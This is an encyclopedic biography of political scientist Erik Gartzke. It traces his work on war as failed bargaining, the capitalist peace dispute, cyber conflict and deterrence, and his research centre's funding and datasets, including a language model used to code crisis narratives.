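# Erik Gartzke: from the bargaining theory of war to cyber conflict, military automation and AI

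## Training, first appointments and the theory of war as failed bargaining, to 2007

Erik Gartzke is an American political scientist at the University of California, San Diego (UC San Diego) who studies why states go to war and why they usually do not. Gartzke starts from the idea that a war is a failed bargain, one that leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have struck beforehand. The costs of fighting are central to that idea, and machines that fight in place of soldiers change those costs. People concerned with military AI therefore read Gartzke's work, though its main arguments date from the 1990s.

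### Education and appointments

Gartzke earned his first degree, in history, at the University of San Francisco, according to Cato Unbound, an online journal of debate. He received a doctorate in political science from the University of Iowa in 1997. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, says he served as an infantry officer and combat engineer in the US Army Reserve.

Gartzke's first permanent post was at Pennsylvania State University, from 1997 to 2000. Gartzke then worked at Columbia University until 2007, and its Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies still lists Gartzke as a senior research scholar. In 2007 Gartzke moved to UC San Diego, and now directs the Center for Peace and Security Studies there. Gartzke has also held temporary posts at Dartmouth, Sciences Po in Paris, the Naval Postgraduate School, UC Santa Barbara, the University of Essex and, according to the Washington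 think tank Defense Priorities, the Australian Defense College.

### War as failed bargaining

Every side in a war loses lives and money, even the winner, yet wars recur. James Fearon, then a political scientist at the University of Chicago, set out to explain why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Most of Gartzke's early theory builds on this article. Fearon thanked Gartzke, who was then two years away from his doctorate, for comments on it.

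Every war ends in some division of whatever the two sides were fighting over. Had they agreed to that division before fighting, both would have kept the lives and money they lost in the war. Showing that a government wanted something badly, expected to win, or had no world police to fear does not by itself explain why the two sides failed to make that deal.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. In a war, A would win all of it with probability p, and fighting would cost A cA and B cB. War is then worth, on average, p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − cA to war, and B prefers any that gives A less than p + cB. The bargaining range lies between those two figures, and its width is cA + cB. Since both costs are above zero, there is always some deal that both prefer to war. Fearon needs three assumptions for this result: that one true probability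 of victory exists, even if nobody knows it; that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and that the sides can divide the prize at any point.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has a 0.6 chance of winning and that war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than fighting. If B instead believes its own chance of winning is 0.7, while A still puts A's chance at 0.6, B will demand at least 0.6 and A at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no split satisfies both. A deal is still possible with some over-optimism. If B put its chance at 0.55, the demands would total 0.95, leaving a narrow range of acceptable splits. The range disappears only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war, which is 1.2 here.

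B's belief also needs an explanation. Fearon borrows a principle from the game theorist John Harsanyi that two rational people with the same information should arrive at the same odds. If A and B rationally disagree, then at least one of them knows something the other does not. It may concern weapons, plans or resolve (how much loss a side will accept to get its way). Talking does not resolve the disagreement because both sides have reason to mislead. A half-hearted government gets better terms by sounding determined, so determined words prove little. A strong government may keep quiet about its strength because an enemy who knew of it would prepare.

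The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5 is one of Fearon's cases. Many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who suspected that the army's policy of secrecy contributed to this. The British, Japan's new allies, had a better idea of what the army could do.

A deal can also fail because one side will not keep it. Suppose B is growing fast and in ten years will be able to demand most of the territory. B would promise restraint today to avoid a war while it is weak, but no court can hold it to that promise later, so A may prefer to fight now. This is a commitment problem. Fearon argues that B's growth can lead to war only because B cannot bind itself. If it could, it would promise A enough to prevent a war.

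Fearon allowed one more possible explanation for war, a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but he thought it mattered little. Few prizes are truly indivisible when money or a lottery can stand in for a split. Princes once bought and sold land, Mafia families have used lotteries to allot construction contracts, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Robert Powell (2006), another bargaining theorist, argued that the bargaining range is not empty even when the prize is indivisible, and that the real obstacle is again commitment, because whoever loses the lottery has little reason to honour the result.

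### "War Is in the Error Term"

In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke adopted Fearon's theory but cut its list of causes of war down to one. Commitment problems easily explain why a war starts, Gartzke argued, but not why it stops. Suppose A attacks a rising B and cripples it. A will now be far stronger in future and cannot credibly promise restraint, so by the same logic B should fight on. If some settlement ends the war, well-informed governments could have foreseen it and signed it at the outset. If no settlement exists, the war continues until one side collapses, and governments that foresee this will nearly always back away from war.

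Gartzke's claim that wars of commitment are intense and rare is the least secure step in the article. He gave no data for it, and Powell later made large, rapid shifts of power central to explaining war. The rest of Gartzke's argument applies to wars that come from uncertainty and bluffing, whatever share of all wars they make up.

Uncertainty and bluffing cannot always produce a war, because some offers will be good enough for the two sides to settle. Gartzke argues that nothing systematic distinguishes the crises that end in war from those that do not. War follows when one side underestimates the other's reservation price, which is the least the other will accept instead of fighting, and peace follows when it overestimates that price and offers too much. If governments know that some factor makes a certain kind of opponent hold out for more, they will offer that opponent more, and the factor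 will stop causing wars. If they do not know of the factor, it cannot shape what they demand.

The title refers to the error term in statistics, the part of an outcome that a model's known factors leave unexplained. Gartzke draws a parallel with the stock market, where today's price already reflects what traders know, so only surprises move it, and nobody can forecast a surprise. Poker is similar in that nobody would bet if every hand were face up, and once a player shows a habit, the others learn it and adjust.

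The conclusion for statistical research is narrower than the title suggests. Researchers studying thousands of pairs of countries can still identify those that have no quarrel or no means of reaching each other. Most pairs are like that, so a study can look impressive mainly because it predicts peace. Researchers can also test whether some kinds of state are better at showing their resolve short of war, and so fight less often. But if Gartzke is right, when both sides in a crisis are willing and able to fight, even the best forecast of whether it will become a war will do about as well as chance.

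The argument is a bigger problem for case studies. On this view, a historian who shows that certain conditions came before a particular war hasn't explained why it broke out, because whether those conditions led to war was a matter of chance, like a coin toss. A critic who then finds the same conditions without a war hasn't refuted anything, because the theory expects such cases.

This argument assumes that leaders' beliefs are right on average. If leaders share a bias, such as overrating their own armies, an outsider who knows about it can forecast war better than the argument allows. Gartzke accepts this but treats it as a separate theory of misperception. Anyone who thinks leaders are predictably overconfident therefore has reason to reject the pessimism about forecasting, even if the logic is sound.

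The mathematics contained an error, however, which Gartzke and Damon Coletta corrected in print. In the 1999 example, two states divide $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War costs A $20. Only B knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to a ceiling C of at most $50. A makes a single demand, d, and B either accepts it or fights. B fights when its share, 100 − d, is worth less to it than war, so the chance of war is (d − 50)/C. Gartzke had assumed that A would base its demand on the average opponent and ask for 50 + C/2, in which case half of all opponents would fight.

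But A pays for each of those wars, and so has reason to ask for a little less. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, wrote out what A can expect from a demand:

[(d − 50)/C] × 30 + [1 − (d − 50)/C] × d

The first part is the chance of war times the $30 that war is worth to A, and the second is the chance of peace times the demand. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best demand of 40 + C/2, which is $10 lower than before. The chance of war becomes 1/2 − 10/C, which is 30% with a ceiling of $50 and 10% with a ceiling of $25.

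The exact figure mattered because Gartzke had proposed testing the theory by checking whether crises that met the conditions for war ended in fighting about half the time. After the correction, the expected rate depends on A's costs and the spread of B's costs. Researchers can't measure either well, so they do not know what rate to look for. Coletta and Gartzke concluded that large samples have less of an advantage over case studies than Gartzke had claimed in his 1999 article.

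The correction also qualifies the original thesis. A knows its own costs, and the higher they are, the less it demands and the less often it ends up fighting. Something one of the parties knows therefore helps determine how often crises become wars, though which crises do so is still a matter of luck.

Gartzke used the same reasoning to defend other people's theories. Political scientists had long observed that democracies rarely fight each other, a pattern they call the democratic peace. In 2003 Sebastian Rosato claimed to have discredited the theories that explain it. In *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005) replied that most of those theories are claims about probability, and that Rosato had not accounted for how his choice of cases biased the result.

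### "The Capitalist Peace" and the dispute over it

Despite that defence, Gartzke was not convinced that shared democracy itself explained the peace. In 1998 Gartzke had proposed that democracies keep the peace with one another largely because they have little to fight about, and had tested this using an index of how similar states' preferences are. *Preferences and the Democratic Peace* (2000) continued the argument over whether peace between democracies comes from shared democracy or from a lack of motive to fight.

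Economics entered with *Investing in the Peace* (2001), which Gartzke wrote with Quan Li and Charles Boehmer. An old liberal argument holds that trading partners avoid war because war would cost them their trade. Gartzke and the two co-authors thought that bargaining theory undercuts it. If everyone can see that a country has a great deal to lose, its opponent can simply demand more, and the loss goes into the bargain like any other known fact. (Coletta and Gartzke's correction makes this objection less than airtight, since in the corrected model a demanding state with more to lose does fight less often.)

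They argue that open markets give leaders a way to prove resolve. When the leader of an economy open to foreign capital threatens war, frightened investors move their money elsewhere. A leader who was bluffing would probably back down rather than accept this public loss, so keeping up the threat is evidence of resolve. The other side can then judge the leader's resolve, which it could otherwise have done only by fighting, and adjust its offer in time to avoid war.

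"The Capitalist Peace" (2007) combined these ideas. Economic development makes land less worth conquering, shared interests give states less to fight over, and open capital markets let governments show resolve without fighting. UC San Diego's *Publications* page lists it as the *American Journal of Political Science*'s best article of that year.

Gartzke tested the claim on pairs of countries, year by year, from the 1950s to 1992. The outcome was militarized interstate disputes, which range from threats of force to open war. The explanatory variables included joint democracy, dependence on trade, development, similarity of interests and a measure of financial openness from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), with controls for region and the passage of time. Development, free markets and similar interests were each associated with fewer disputes. The controversial result was that the other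 variables accounted for the effect that standard tests had credited to democracy.

Gartzke published an early reply to critics of this line of work in Reason, a libertarian magazine. He had used the same data as most democratic-peace scholars, and he pointed out that if democracies do not fight each other, neither do advanced free-market economies. That is a fair debating point, but the two groups are largely the same countries. Any attempt to separate the effects of democracy and capitalism therefore depends on the minority of pairs that have one without the other, and small choices about which pairs to include can greatly affect the results.

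Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, went after exactly those choices. Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, traced Gartzke's result on democracy to three of them:

- **Missing cases.** Observations from before 1966, and those containing certain communist countries, had dropped out of the sample. A regression discards any case with a gap in its data, so adding a variable with many gaps changes the sample as well as the model. Democracy may seem to lose its effect only because the cases that showed the effect have gone.
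- **Regional controls.** Democracies cluster in a few parts of the world. A model that adjusts for region can therefore credit geography with some of the peace that belongs to democracy.
- **Time.** Gartzke's model, in Dafoe's view, handled the passage of time wrongly.

Dafoe acknowledged that Gartzke and other critics had made valuable contributions to the field, but he still considered the democratic peace one of the most robust associations in international relations.

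"The Capitalist Peace" claims that development, open markets and shared interests are associated with peace, and that democracy adds nothing once those are in the model. Dafoe's objections to the second claim are serious, because a finding of no effect is only as reliable as the sample behind it. They give much less reason to doubt that rich, open economies are peaceful with one another.

Later work has mostly contradicted Gartzke on democracy. Dafoe returned to the question with John Oneal and Bruce Russett, two leading democratic-peace scholars, and the title of a summary of their article states the result: *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) asked how strong another cause would have to be to explain away the democratic peace. Their standard, the Cornfield conditions, requires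 that cause to be at least as strongly associated with democracy as democracy is with peace. When they applied it decade by decade to variables from Gartzke's own data, only financial openness met it, and only in the 1980s. They could not test financial openness for the 1950s because the IMF measure has no data for that decade.

Gartzke maintained his position, in part by testing it on different data. Some militarized disputes begin with a subordinate's mistake, such as a patrol straying over a border, and reveal little about what leaders want. Gartzke therefore repeated the comparison using international crises, which involve decisions by national leaders, and again found that similar interests, markets and development accounted for the peace among liberal states.

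Another response came from Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), who suggested in *Permanent Friends?* that how much a shared regime type draws states together depends on how common and how strong democracies are. When democracies are few and autocracies are powerful, being a democracy distinguishes friends from enemies. As democracies multiply, a government learns less from knowing that another state is one. If that is right, a single estimate of democracy's effect for the whole period since 1950, whether Gartzke's or a critic's, averages over decades in which that effect differed.

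## Cyber conflict, deterrence and the collaboration with Jon Lindsay, 2007 to 2026

In 2007, the year Gartzke moved to UC San Diego, attackers apparently in Russia knocked Estonian websites offline. Similar attacks accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, an apparently American or Israeli computer worm that had damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. By 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, was warning of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor". Many analysts thought rich countries had the most to fear, because they depend heavily on computers that hackers anywhere can reach.

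### "The Myth of Cyberwar"

In "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013), Gartzke objected that these analysts had described the harm hackers could do without explaining what anyone would gain from it. Most violence that people could commit never happens. Drivers could easily run down pedestrians crossing in front of them, and the United States could probably conquer Canada, but neither has a reason to.

In a dispute, an attacker can use force to coerce or to conquer. Coercion means hurting an opponent, or threatening to, until it chooses to comply. Conquest means taking what the attacker wants without the opponent's consent. Gartzke argued that cyberattacks are usually ineffective for both unless the attacker combines them with other kinds of force.

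Cyberattacks are bad at conquest because most of the damage is temporary. Engineers restore power and reopen airports. Yielding would not recover the money lost in the meantime, so the loss gives the target little reason to yield. A cyberattack affects the outcome only if the attacker does something lasting before the damage is repaired. Similarly, artillery in the First World War could clear an enemy trench, but infantry still had to break through.

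Gartzke thought Panetta's comparison with Pearl Harbor supported the opposite conclusion. Japan wanted to cripple American forces long enough to seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia, fortify the western Pacific and negotiate a peace. Gartzke compares a cyberattack to an imaginary version of the raid in which Japan's bombs could disable ships only for hours, days or perhaps weeks. In that case, Japan would have started a total war and gained almost nothing, unless it was ready to invade the US mainland, which it never seriously planned to do.

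Coercion has a different problem because the target has to believe the threat. Suppose a foreign power can switch off American military radio networks at will. Anyone could claim this ability, so the United States will want proof, but proof would help its engineers find the flaw and repair it. Gartzke calls such weapons "use and lose" capabilities. By contrast, rivals learned about stealth aircraft in the 1990s and still had no good way to counter them, so the United States could threaten to use them without making them less effective.

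Anonymity, which many analysts consider the hacker's great advantage, also makes coercion harder. A target cannot give in to an attacker it cannot identify, and it may receive demands from people who had nothing to do with the attack.

Fearon's model shows how these problems combine. In the earlier example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning the disputed territory, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and B would let A have up to 0.7 to avoid war. Suppose A now finds a way to shut down B's radar and radios for a week, which would raise A's chance of winning to 0.9 if it attacked that week. War would then be worth 0.8 to A. If B knew this and couldn't prevent it, B would concede 0.8 rather than fight. But if A tells B, B repairs the flaw and A's chance falls back to 0.6. If A keeps quiet, B still offers no more than 0.7, so A does best to attack without warning if it has an army ready to move,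 and gains nothing from the flaw if it has no army.

Gartzke therefore predicted that cyberattacks would mostly help states that were already strong. Russia could back up the attacks on Estonia with military and diplomatic pressure, and it sent tanks into Georgia. Iran could not answer Stuxnet with a military strike on the United States. A powerful state also loses less by revealing one way into a network if it has others in reserve.

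He was less sure whether cyberattacks make war between armies more likely. If networks are easier to attack than to defend, an invading army may suffer more, because it relies more on communications than the defenders do. But the side that strikes first may be able to disable its opponent's networks before the opponent can respond.

The claim about coercion is weaker for vague threats than for specific ones, since a government known for its skilled hackers might worry an opponent without pointing to any particular flaw. Espionage is an important exception to the claim about temporary damage, because nobody can take back a stolen secret. Gartzke accepted that spying was the internet's most important contribution to conflict, and he thought it might reduce war. If governments can no longer count on keeping secrets, they have less hope of surprising each other and can more easily reach a deal.

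### Harm short of war

The same issue of the journal *International Security* included an article by Lucas Kello, a political scientist at Oxford, who thought scholars were neglecting a cyber revolution. The political scientist Jon Lindsay challenged Kello in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange in which they argued over how to interpret harm that falls short of war. Lindsay disclosed that he had read drafts of Gartzke's article and was working with him on a related project.

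Kello granted, for the sake of argument, that cyberattacks had killed nobody and were poor tools of coercion, but argued that they could still cause a crisis nobody wanted. A government might mistake spying for preparation for an attack. Hackers who answer to no government might do enough damage to drag states into a confrontation. During the 2007 attacks, Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause.

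Lindsay had argued that cyberattacks are common below the level of war because they are of little use for coercion or conquest. They suit espionage, piracy and protest. A government deciding whether to respond with force still has to ask what it would gain. He also doubted that serious attacks were cheap enough for small groups. The United States had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the cost of building up the intelligence agencies involved. Lindsay asked why there had not been more major cyberattacks if attacking was so easy.

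Kello replied by asking where all the nuclear attacks were. Governments may hold back because they fear retaliation, so the absence of catastrophic cyberattacks does not prove that cyberweapons are weak. This is a good answer to Lindsay's question, but it does little to support Kello's worry about escalation, because governments that fear retaliation also have a reason to keep a crisis under control.

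Later research has favoured Lindsay and Gartzke on escalation. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica and Shawn Lonergan argued that states tend to respond to cyberattacks late and moderately, often with economic or legal measures. Lindsay suggested in a review of the book that cyber activity may be "a symptom of strategic stability", according to *Technology, Non-State Actors and the Crisis of Liberal Governance* (2025), an editorial in *Perspectives on Politics*. Past restraint makes the accident that Kello fears look less likely, but cannot rule it out.

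Gartzke and Lindsay's own explanation for this pattern is based on the stability-instability paradox, an idea from the Cold War. When both sides fear a major war, they can risk small ones, because each expects the other not to escalate. In *National Security Cyber Strategy*, a talk from January 2017, Gartzke applied this to the internet, where low-level attacks are frequent and large ones are difficult and bring little reward.

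### Jon Lindsay and the uses of deception

According to Lindsay's CV (2026), he earned a master's degree in computer science at Stanford in 1996, served as a US Navy intelligence officer until 2003 and completed a doctorate in political science at MIT in 2011. He then spent four years at UC San Diego, where the collaboration began, before moving to Toronto and later to Georgia Tech. Lindsay had studied how militaries use information technology and had written a detailed case study of Stuxnet, while Gartzke contributed bargaining theory and long experience with statistics on conflict.

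Their first joint article, "Weaving Tangled Webs" (2015), was about whether a state should protect its networks by defending them or by deterring attackers. In Gartzke's summary, each method has flaws, and deception improves both. An intruder succeeds by fooling someone, for example by using a stolen password to pass as an employee. But the intruder also has to trust what it finds inside, so the defender can plant false plans among the real ones or let the intruder steal a file that infects its own computers.

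Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real weapon design is worth 10 to a rival and a false one wastes work worth 10. If one design in ten is false, each theft is worth 8 on average. If half are false, the average is zero. The defender has reduced the reward for stealing without keeping the thief out or identifying the thief. Gartzke sees deception as playing the same role in cyberspace that deterrence plays with nuclear weapons.

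In a separate article that year, "Tipping the Scales", Lindsay examined the problem of identifying attackers. In his talk, Gartzke says attackers are harder to identify in small, cursory attacks, which are numerous and do little damage, than in the few intense ones, which have greater consequences. Someone planning a very damaging attack therefore cannot count on staying hidden.

### Secret access to nuclear command systems

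Gartzke and Lindsay's other well-known cyber article, *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (a 2016 working paper that became a journal article in 2017), is much less reassuring. It is about a crisis between two nuclear powers in which one has used hacking to interfere with the other's nuclear weapons or the systems its leaders use to control them.

Nuclear deterrence depends on openness. A government shows its rivals that it has the weapons and could retaliate, so that they know how much damage they would suffer in a war. Cyber operations, however, have to be kept secret. If state A has gained access to state B's command systems and believes it can stop B from retaliating, A has less to fear from a war and is less willing to back down. B does not know about the intrusion, so it assumes that A is as frightened as before and is bluffing, and it stands firm too.

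In an ordinary dispute, A could show B its advantage and get a better deal without fighting. Here it can't, because B would then repair the weakness. Gartzke said in the 2017 talk that a state can lose its deterrent without knowing it. A could also overestimate how well its access would work, and so risk war with an opponent that can still strike back.

The danger comes from the same need for secrecy that, according to "The Myth of Cyberwar", makes hacking a poor tool of coercion. The danger also qualifies the article's hopeful suggestion that more spying would mean less war. Spying makes a deal easier when both sides know that their secrets are out, but when only one side knows, the two disagree more than before about who would win.

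Gartzke and Lindsay presented this as a theoretical argument about an unusual kind of crisis. Lindsay returned to the subject alone in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), which warned that command systems were becoming more digital and that rivals had reasons to break into them, both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable weapons in war. He wrote that most nuclear powers have some ability to do this, although the practical difficulties are considerable.

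### Deterrence across several kinds of weapon

The nuclear article was part of a larger project on cross-domain deterrence, which means using threats or capabilities of one kind to deter actions of another, such as threatening economic sanctions to deter a cyberattack. Gartzke told the 2017 audience that deterrence in cyberspace "will not occur in cyberspace".

The project produced two books. *Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2019) collected other scholars' work, and Gartzke and Lindsay, as editors, mostly held back their own views. They set these out in *Elements of Deterrence* (2024), which combines revised articles with new material. On the book's website, they sum up its main finding as "in deterrence, all good things do not go together".

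Governments want their armed forces to deter rivals, win if deterrence fails, keep costs down and avoid provoking a war. Forces that are good for one aim can be bad for another. A hidden submarine, for instance, is hard to destroy but may not impress a rival that cannot see it. A warship anchored off the coast is a clear warning but an easy target.

The book examines what each kind of force does best:

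- **Land.** Troops stationed in an allied country make a promise to defend it believable, because they are already there and cannot easily leave.
- **Sea.** Ships can turn up almost anywhere, which extends a state's influence. They can leave just as easily, so rivals are less certain what the state would actually fight for.
- **Air.** The chapter on air power concerns automation and the cost of fighting.
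- **Space.** Reconnaissance satellites give early warning of an attack. That takes away the advantage of surprise without making the satellites' owner any keener to attack.
- **Cyber.** Hacking is unsuited to war and ideal for deception.

On policy, the book challenges "integrated deterrence", the idea that the United States should combine all its military and other tools into a single strategy. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that no combination is best for every purpose, so a government has to decide what it wants most before it chooses its forces. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who has written with Gartzke on nuclear weapons, called the book the authoritative scholarly work on integrated deterrence in a short review.

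*Perspectives on Politics* published five reviews of the book in 2025. Roseanne McManus of Pennsylvania State University wrote that Gartzke and Lindsay wanted "to change how we fundamentally think about deterrence". The journal's editors reported that Lauren Sukin of the London School of Economics and two other reviewers saw value in the book's attention to the tension between winning and warning, meaning that the weapons that win a war are not always the ones that prevent it.

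The book's definition of deterrence is open to criticism because, according to Kroenig, it includes accommodation as well as coercion, defence and deception. Accommodation is usually an alternative to deterrence, and if it counts as deterrence, it is hard to say when deterrence has failed. The book's claims about particular forces do not depend on this definition, and researchers can test them separately. Gartzke and a co-author tested the claims about satellites against records of militarized disputes.

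Gartzke has continued to work on deterrence theory. CIDCM, a conflict research centre at the University of Maryland, announced that he would give a lecture titled "Rethinking Rational Deterrence Theory" on 18 February 2026. The announcement has no summary of the argument.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the best test so far of the early claims about cyberwar, because Russia had skilled hackers, a weaker opponent and an army ready to exploit any disruption. CNA, an American research organisation, noted in *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023) that many observers had predicted a catastrophic wave of cyberattacks.

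In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022), Nadiya Kostyuk, a specialist in cyber conflict then at Georgia Tech, and Gartzke found that Russia's cyberattacks had fallen far short of predictions. They argued that cyber and conventional conflict do not directly cause each other, and that both depend on longer-term economic trends. As economies become more integrated, states have more reason to compete over information. This argument resembles the one in "The Capitalist Peace", in which economic development makes land less worth conquering.

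"The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013) predicted that no country would successfully replace conventional war with hacking, and Russia did not. But the article also said that an invader could be expected to attack its target's networks, and that doing so would help strong states most. If that help were large, it should have been obvious in Ukraine. Kostyuk and Gartzke's explanation departs from the article's view of cyberattacks as an aid to conventional force.

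Analysts disagree about how modest the attacks were. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2022, David Cattler and Daniel Black called the absence of cyberwar a myth. More than a year later, CNA found no clear consensus and attributed this partly to the scale of the early expectations. Almost any real campaign would look small compared with the catastrophe people had predicted.

The evidence on coercion is clearer. Gavin Wilde, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, described Russia's cyberattacks as relentless but found that they had backfired, rallying Ukrainians and their foreign supporters. He compared them with past bombing campaigns against civilian infrastructure, which also failed to make societies submit. Gartzke had warned in 2013 that causing damage that could be quickly repaired would antagonise the target without changing its policy. If Wilde is right, this part of Gartzke's argument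 holds even if there were more attacks than Kostyuk and Gartzke thought.

Lindsay has since moved further away from the language of war. He published the book *Age of Deception: Cybersecurity as Secret Statecraft* in 2025. In an article the same year, he also treated Stuxnet as secret statecraft, having earlier studied it as a case of cyber warfare.

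## The Center for Peace and Security Studies and its direction, from 2016

Gartzke and Lindsay's work on deterrence also led to the Center for Peace and Security Studies (cPASS), founded at UC San Diego in 2016. The two had won the grant for their Cross-Domain Deterrence Project three years earlier.

### From a deterrence project to a research centre

That grant came from the Minerva Initiative, a US Defense Department programme that paid for university social science on security. The project began at the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a University of California institute where Lindsay was a research scientist. According to IGCC's annual report for 2014, the grant was to last five years, and the group held its first workshop that July and a conference in November. The grant was one of five Minerva awards IGCC had won by then, worth more than $20 million in total.

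The project grew out of a concern that rich countries now depend on satellites, computer networks and financial systems that a weaker rival can damage cheaply. IGCC's annual report for 2013 listed three questions for the researchers: how unequal access to nuclear, anti-satellite and cyber weapons affects the use of force, whether economic and technological ties make states more willing to compromise, and what happens to deterrence as more actors acquire more kinds of weapons.

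The Minerva Research Initiative listed the original partners as the University of California, Berkeley, and two national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. The project's own *Partners & Sponsors* page lists Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy specifically, along with the Munk School of Global Affairs at the University of Toronto and CIDCM at the University of Maryland.

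With a second award, "An Empirical Approach to Cross-Domain Deterrence", the researchers expanded existing datasets to show which kinds of force states had used, and developed a measure of how uncertainty about a state's strength varies from one kind of force to another. The measure would help bargaining theorists, who attribute many wars to this uncertainty but can rarely observe it. cPASS credits both awards to Minerva and the Office of Naval Research, though only the first appears in the list of Minerva grants in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020).

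In April 2016 the university's vice chancellor for research gave Gartzke permission to establish cPASS. According to cPASS, government funding for security research had grown, but small groups of social scientists lacked the staff to win and manage large grants. The permanent centre was intended partly to provide that staff.

The centre's stated purpose is to bring together the university's existing research on peace and security and to attract outside funding for more, with an emphasis on new forms of conflict between states. An early description listed five subjects: cybersecurity, military automation, weapons of mass destruction, cross-domain deterrence, and intelligence drawn from very large data sets.

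### The Koch grant and the Pentagon's money

That description comes from the university's announcement of 22 August, *UC San Diego's Center for Peace and Security Studies Receives $3.3 Million Grant* (Piercey and Kiderra, 2017). The Charles Koch Foundation, which gives to more than 300 American universities, granted the center $3.32 million over several years to cover running costs, postdoctoral fellows and other researchers, conferences and public outreach.

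The centre would use the grant partly to study whether a US grand strategy of restraint was viable. Supporters of restraint want the United States to fight fewer wars and take on fewer obligations to defend others. The centre would also study how deterrence could keep the country safe, and the costs and risks of American alliances and interventions. William Ruger, the foundation's vice president for research, said such work could challenge the status quo and lead to "innovative, realistic approaches that make America safe".

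The foundation therefore tied its money to particular topics, and Ruger said openly that he hoped for new thinking on foreign policy. But a study of whether restraint is viable can conclude that it is not. The government-funded Cross-Domain Deterrence Project states that its conclusions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the views of the Defense Department or the Office of Naval Research. None of this is evidence that a funder influenced a finding.

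Gartzke won another Minerva award in January 2021, for "Complex Linkages, Ambivalent Ties", a project on economic interdependence and security. His team was one of 15 chosen from about 180 applicants, according to *DOD Awards $20.8M in Grants for Projects to Support Research* (Department of Defense, 2021). The announcement gives the total funding, which averages about $1.4 million per team, but not Gartzke's share.

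He also leads the civilian side of a related project with David Sacko of the US Air Force Academy, under a Minerva scheme that pairs civilian researchers with military colleges. The team set out to study how unequal investment and financial ties give one state power over another, and how they make it harder for allies to act together. It also planned a guide to help officials judge which economic tools might work against China or Russia.

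In "The Capitalist Peace", economic ties mostly helped states avoid war, but here they are also a means of coercion. The two ideas are compatible because economic ties can make a war less likely and still leave the more dependent country with a worse deal. Gartzke and his co-authors had already argued in 2001 that a country with a lot to lose may face larger demands.

In March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was scrapping its social science research, in a press release reprinted by Defence Leaders (2025). Evans (2025), who had won a Minerva award in the same round as Gartzke, wrote in Breaking Defense that the whole Minerva programme had closed and that his team had lost three projects. The five-year deterrence grant should have run out well before the cuts, but it is unclear whether Gartzke's 2021 award was still running.

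### Cataloguing crises

cPASS runs two laboratories, one on escalation in cyber conflict and the other on machine learning. Rex Douglass, the director of the Machine Learning for Social Science Lab, looks for new uses for existing records. Examples include mobile phone data as a substitute for a census and old military maps as a record of roads and other infrastructure. The deputy director, Thomas Scherer, joined in 2017 from the US Institute of Peace.

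The lab aims to catalogue the entire history of international conflict. That means recording which states and other actors existed and when, what weapons and other means they had, how geography limited them, what they did to one another and how it ended.

Douglass and colleagues' dataset of crisis events best illustrates how this works. An older project, International Crisis Behavior, had compiled narratives of 475 crises. Expert readers went through them sentence by sentence and recorded who thought, said or did what, and to whom. The researchers then had a large language model apply the same scheme to the same texts.

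*What is Escalation?* (2024) used these data to study how crises develop. It kept a detail only if two experts, or one expert and the model, had recorded it. The experts' work alone gave 9,358 observations. Adding the model raised the total by 65%, to 15,487, without hiring more readers.

Under this rule, the model cannot add anything that no expert noticed. But the experts and the model all work from the same narratives, so their agreement does not protect against mistakes or gaps in those narratives.

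Researchers could also use the catalogue to test Gartzke's argument in *War Is in the Error Term*. If he was right, even a full record of the public moves in a crisis should do little to predict whether it ends in war.

### Conflict short of war, and other work

Another group at cPASS uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Fearon's basic model has two outcomes, a deal or a war. The centre's theorists add a third, limited attacks short of full-scale war, which they call hassling. Peter Schram, a cPASS collaborator, covers the subject in a 2020 article subtitled "How States Prevent a Preventive War". A state that fears a rising rival can use small attacks to slow the rival's growth, instead of having to fight now or face a stronger opponent later. This makes the commitment problem less severe.

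Schram, Gartzke, Lindsay and Andres Gannon then wrote "The Shadow of Deterrence" (2023), about why states that could fight a larger war settle for gray zone conflict, which is hostile action deliberately kept below the level of open war. In January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, the same four published an article asking why Russia had escalated its gray zone conflict in Ukraine. Gannon has also worked with Douglass and Scherer on a dataset of the kinds of force states use in crises.

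cPASS lists many of its researchers as collaborators, and several work at other universities:

- **Rupal Mehta** studies nuclear weapons, and wrote with Gartzke and Jeffrey Kaplow on why states choose particular kinds of nuclear force. In March 2022 Mehta and Jelena Vićić, a postdoctoral researcher at the centre, published an early article on why Russia's cyberattacks in Ukraine had achieved so little.
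- **Jack Zhang** took a doctorate at UC San Diego in 2018, with Gartzke on the dissertation committee, and now runs the Trade War Lab at the University of Kansas. Zhang is also part of the team working with the Air Force Academy.
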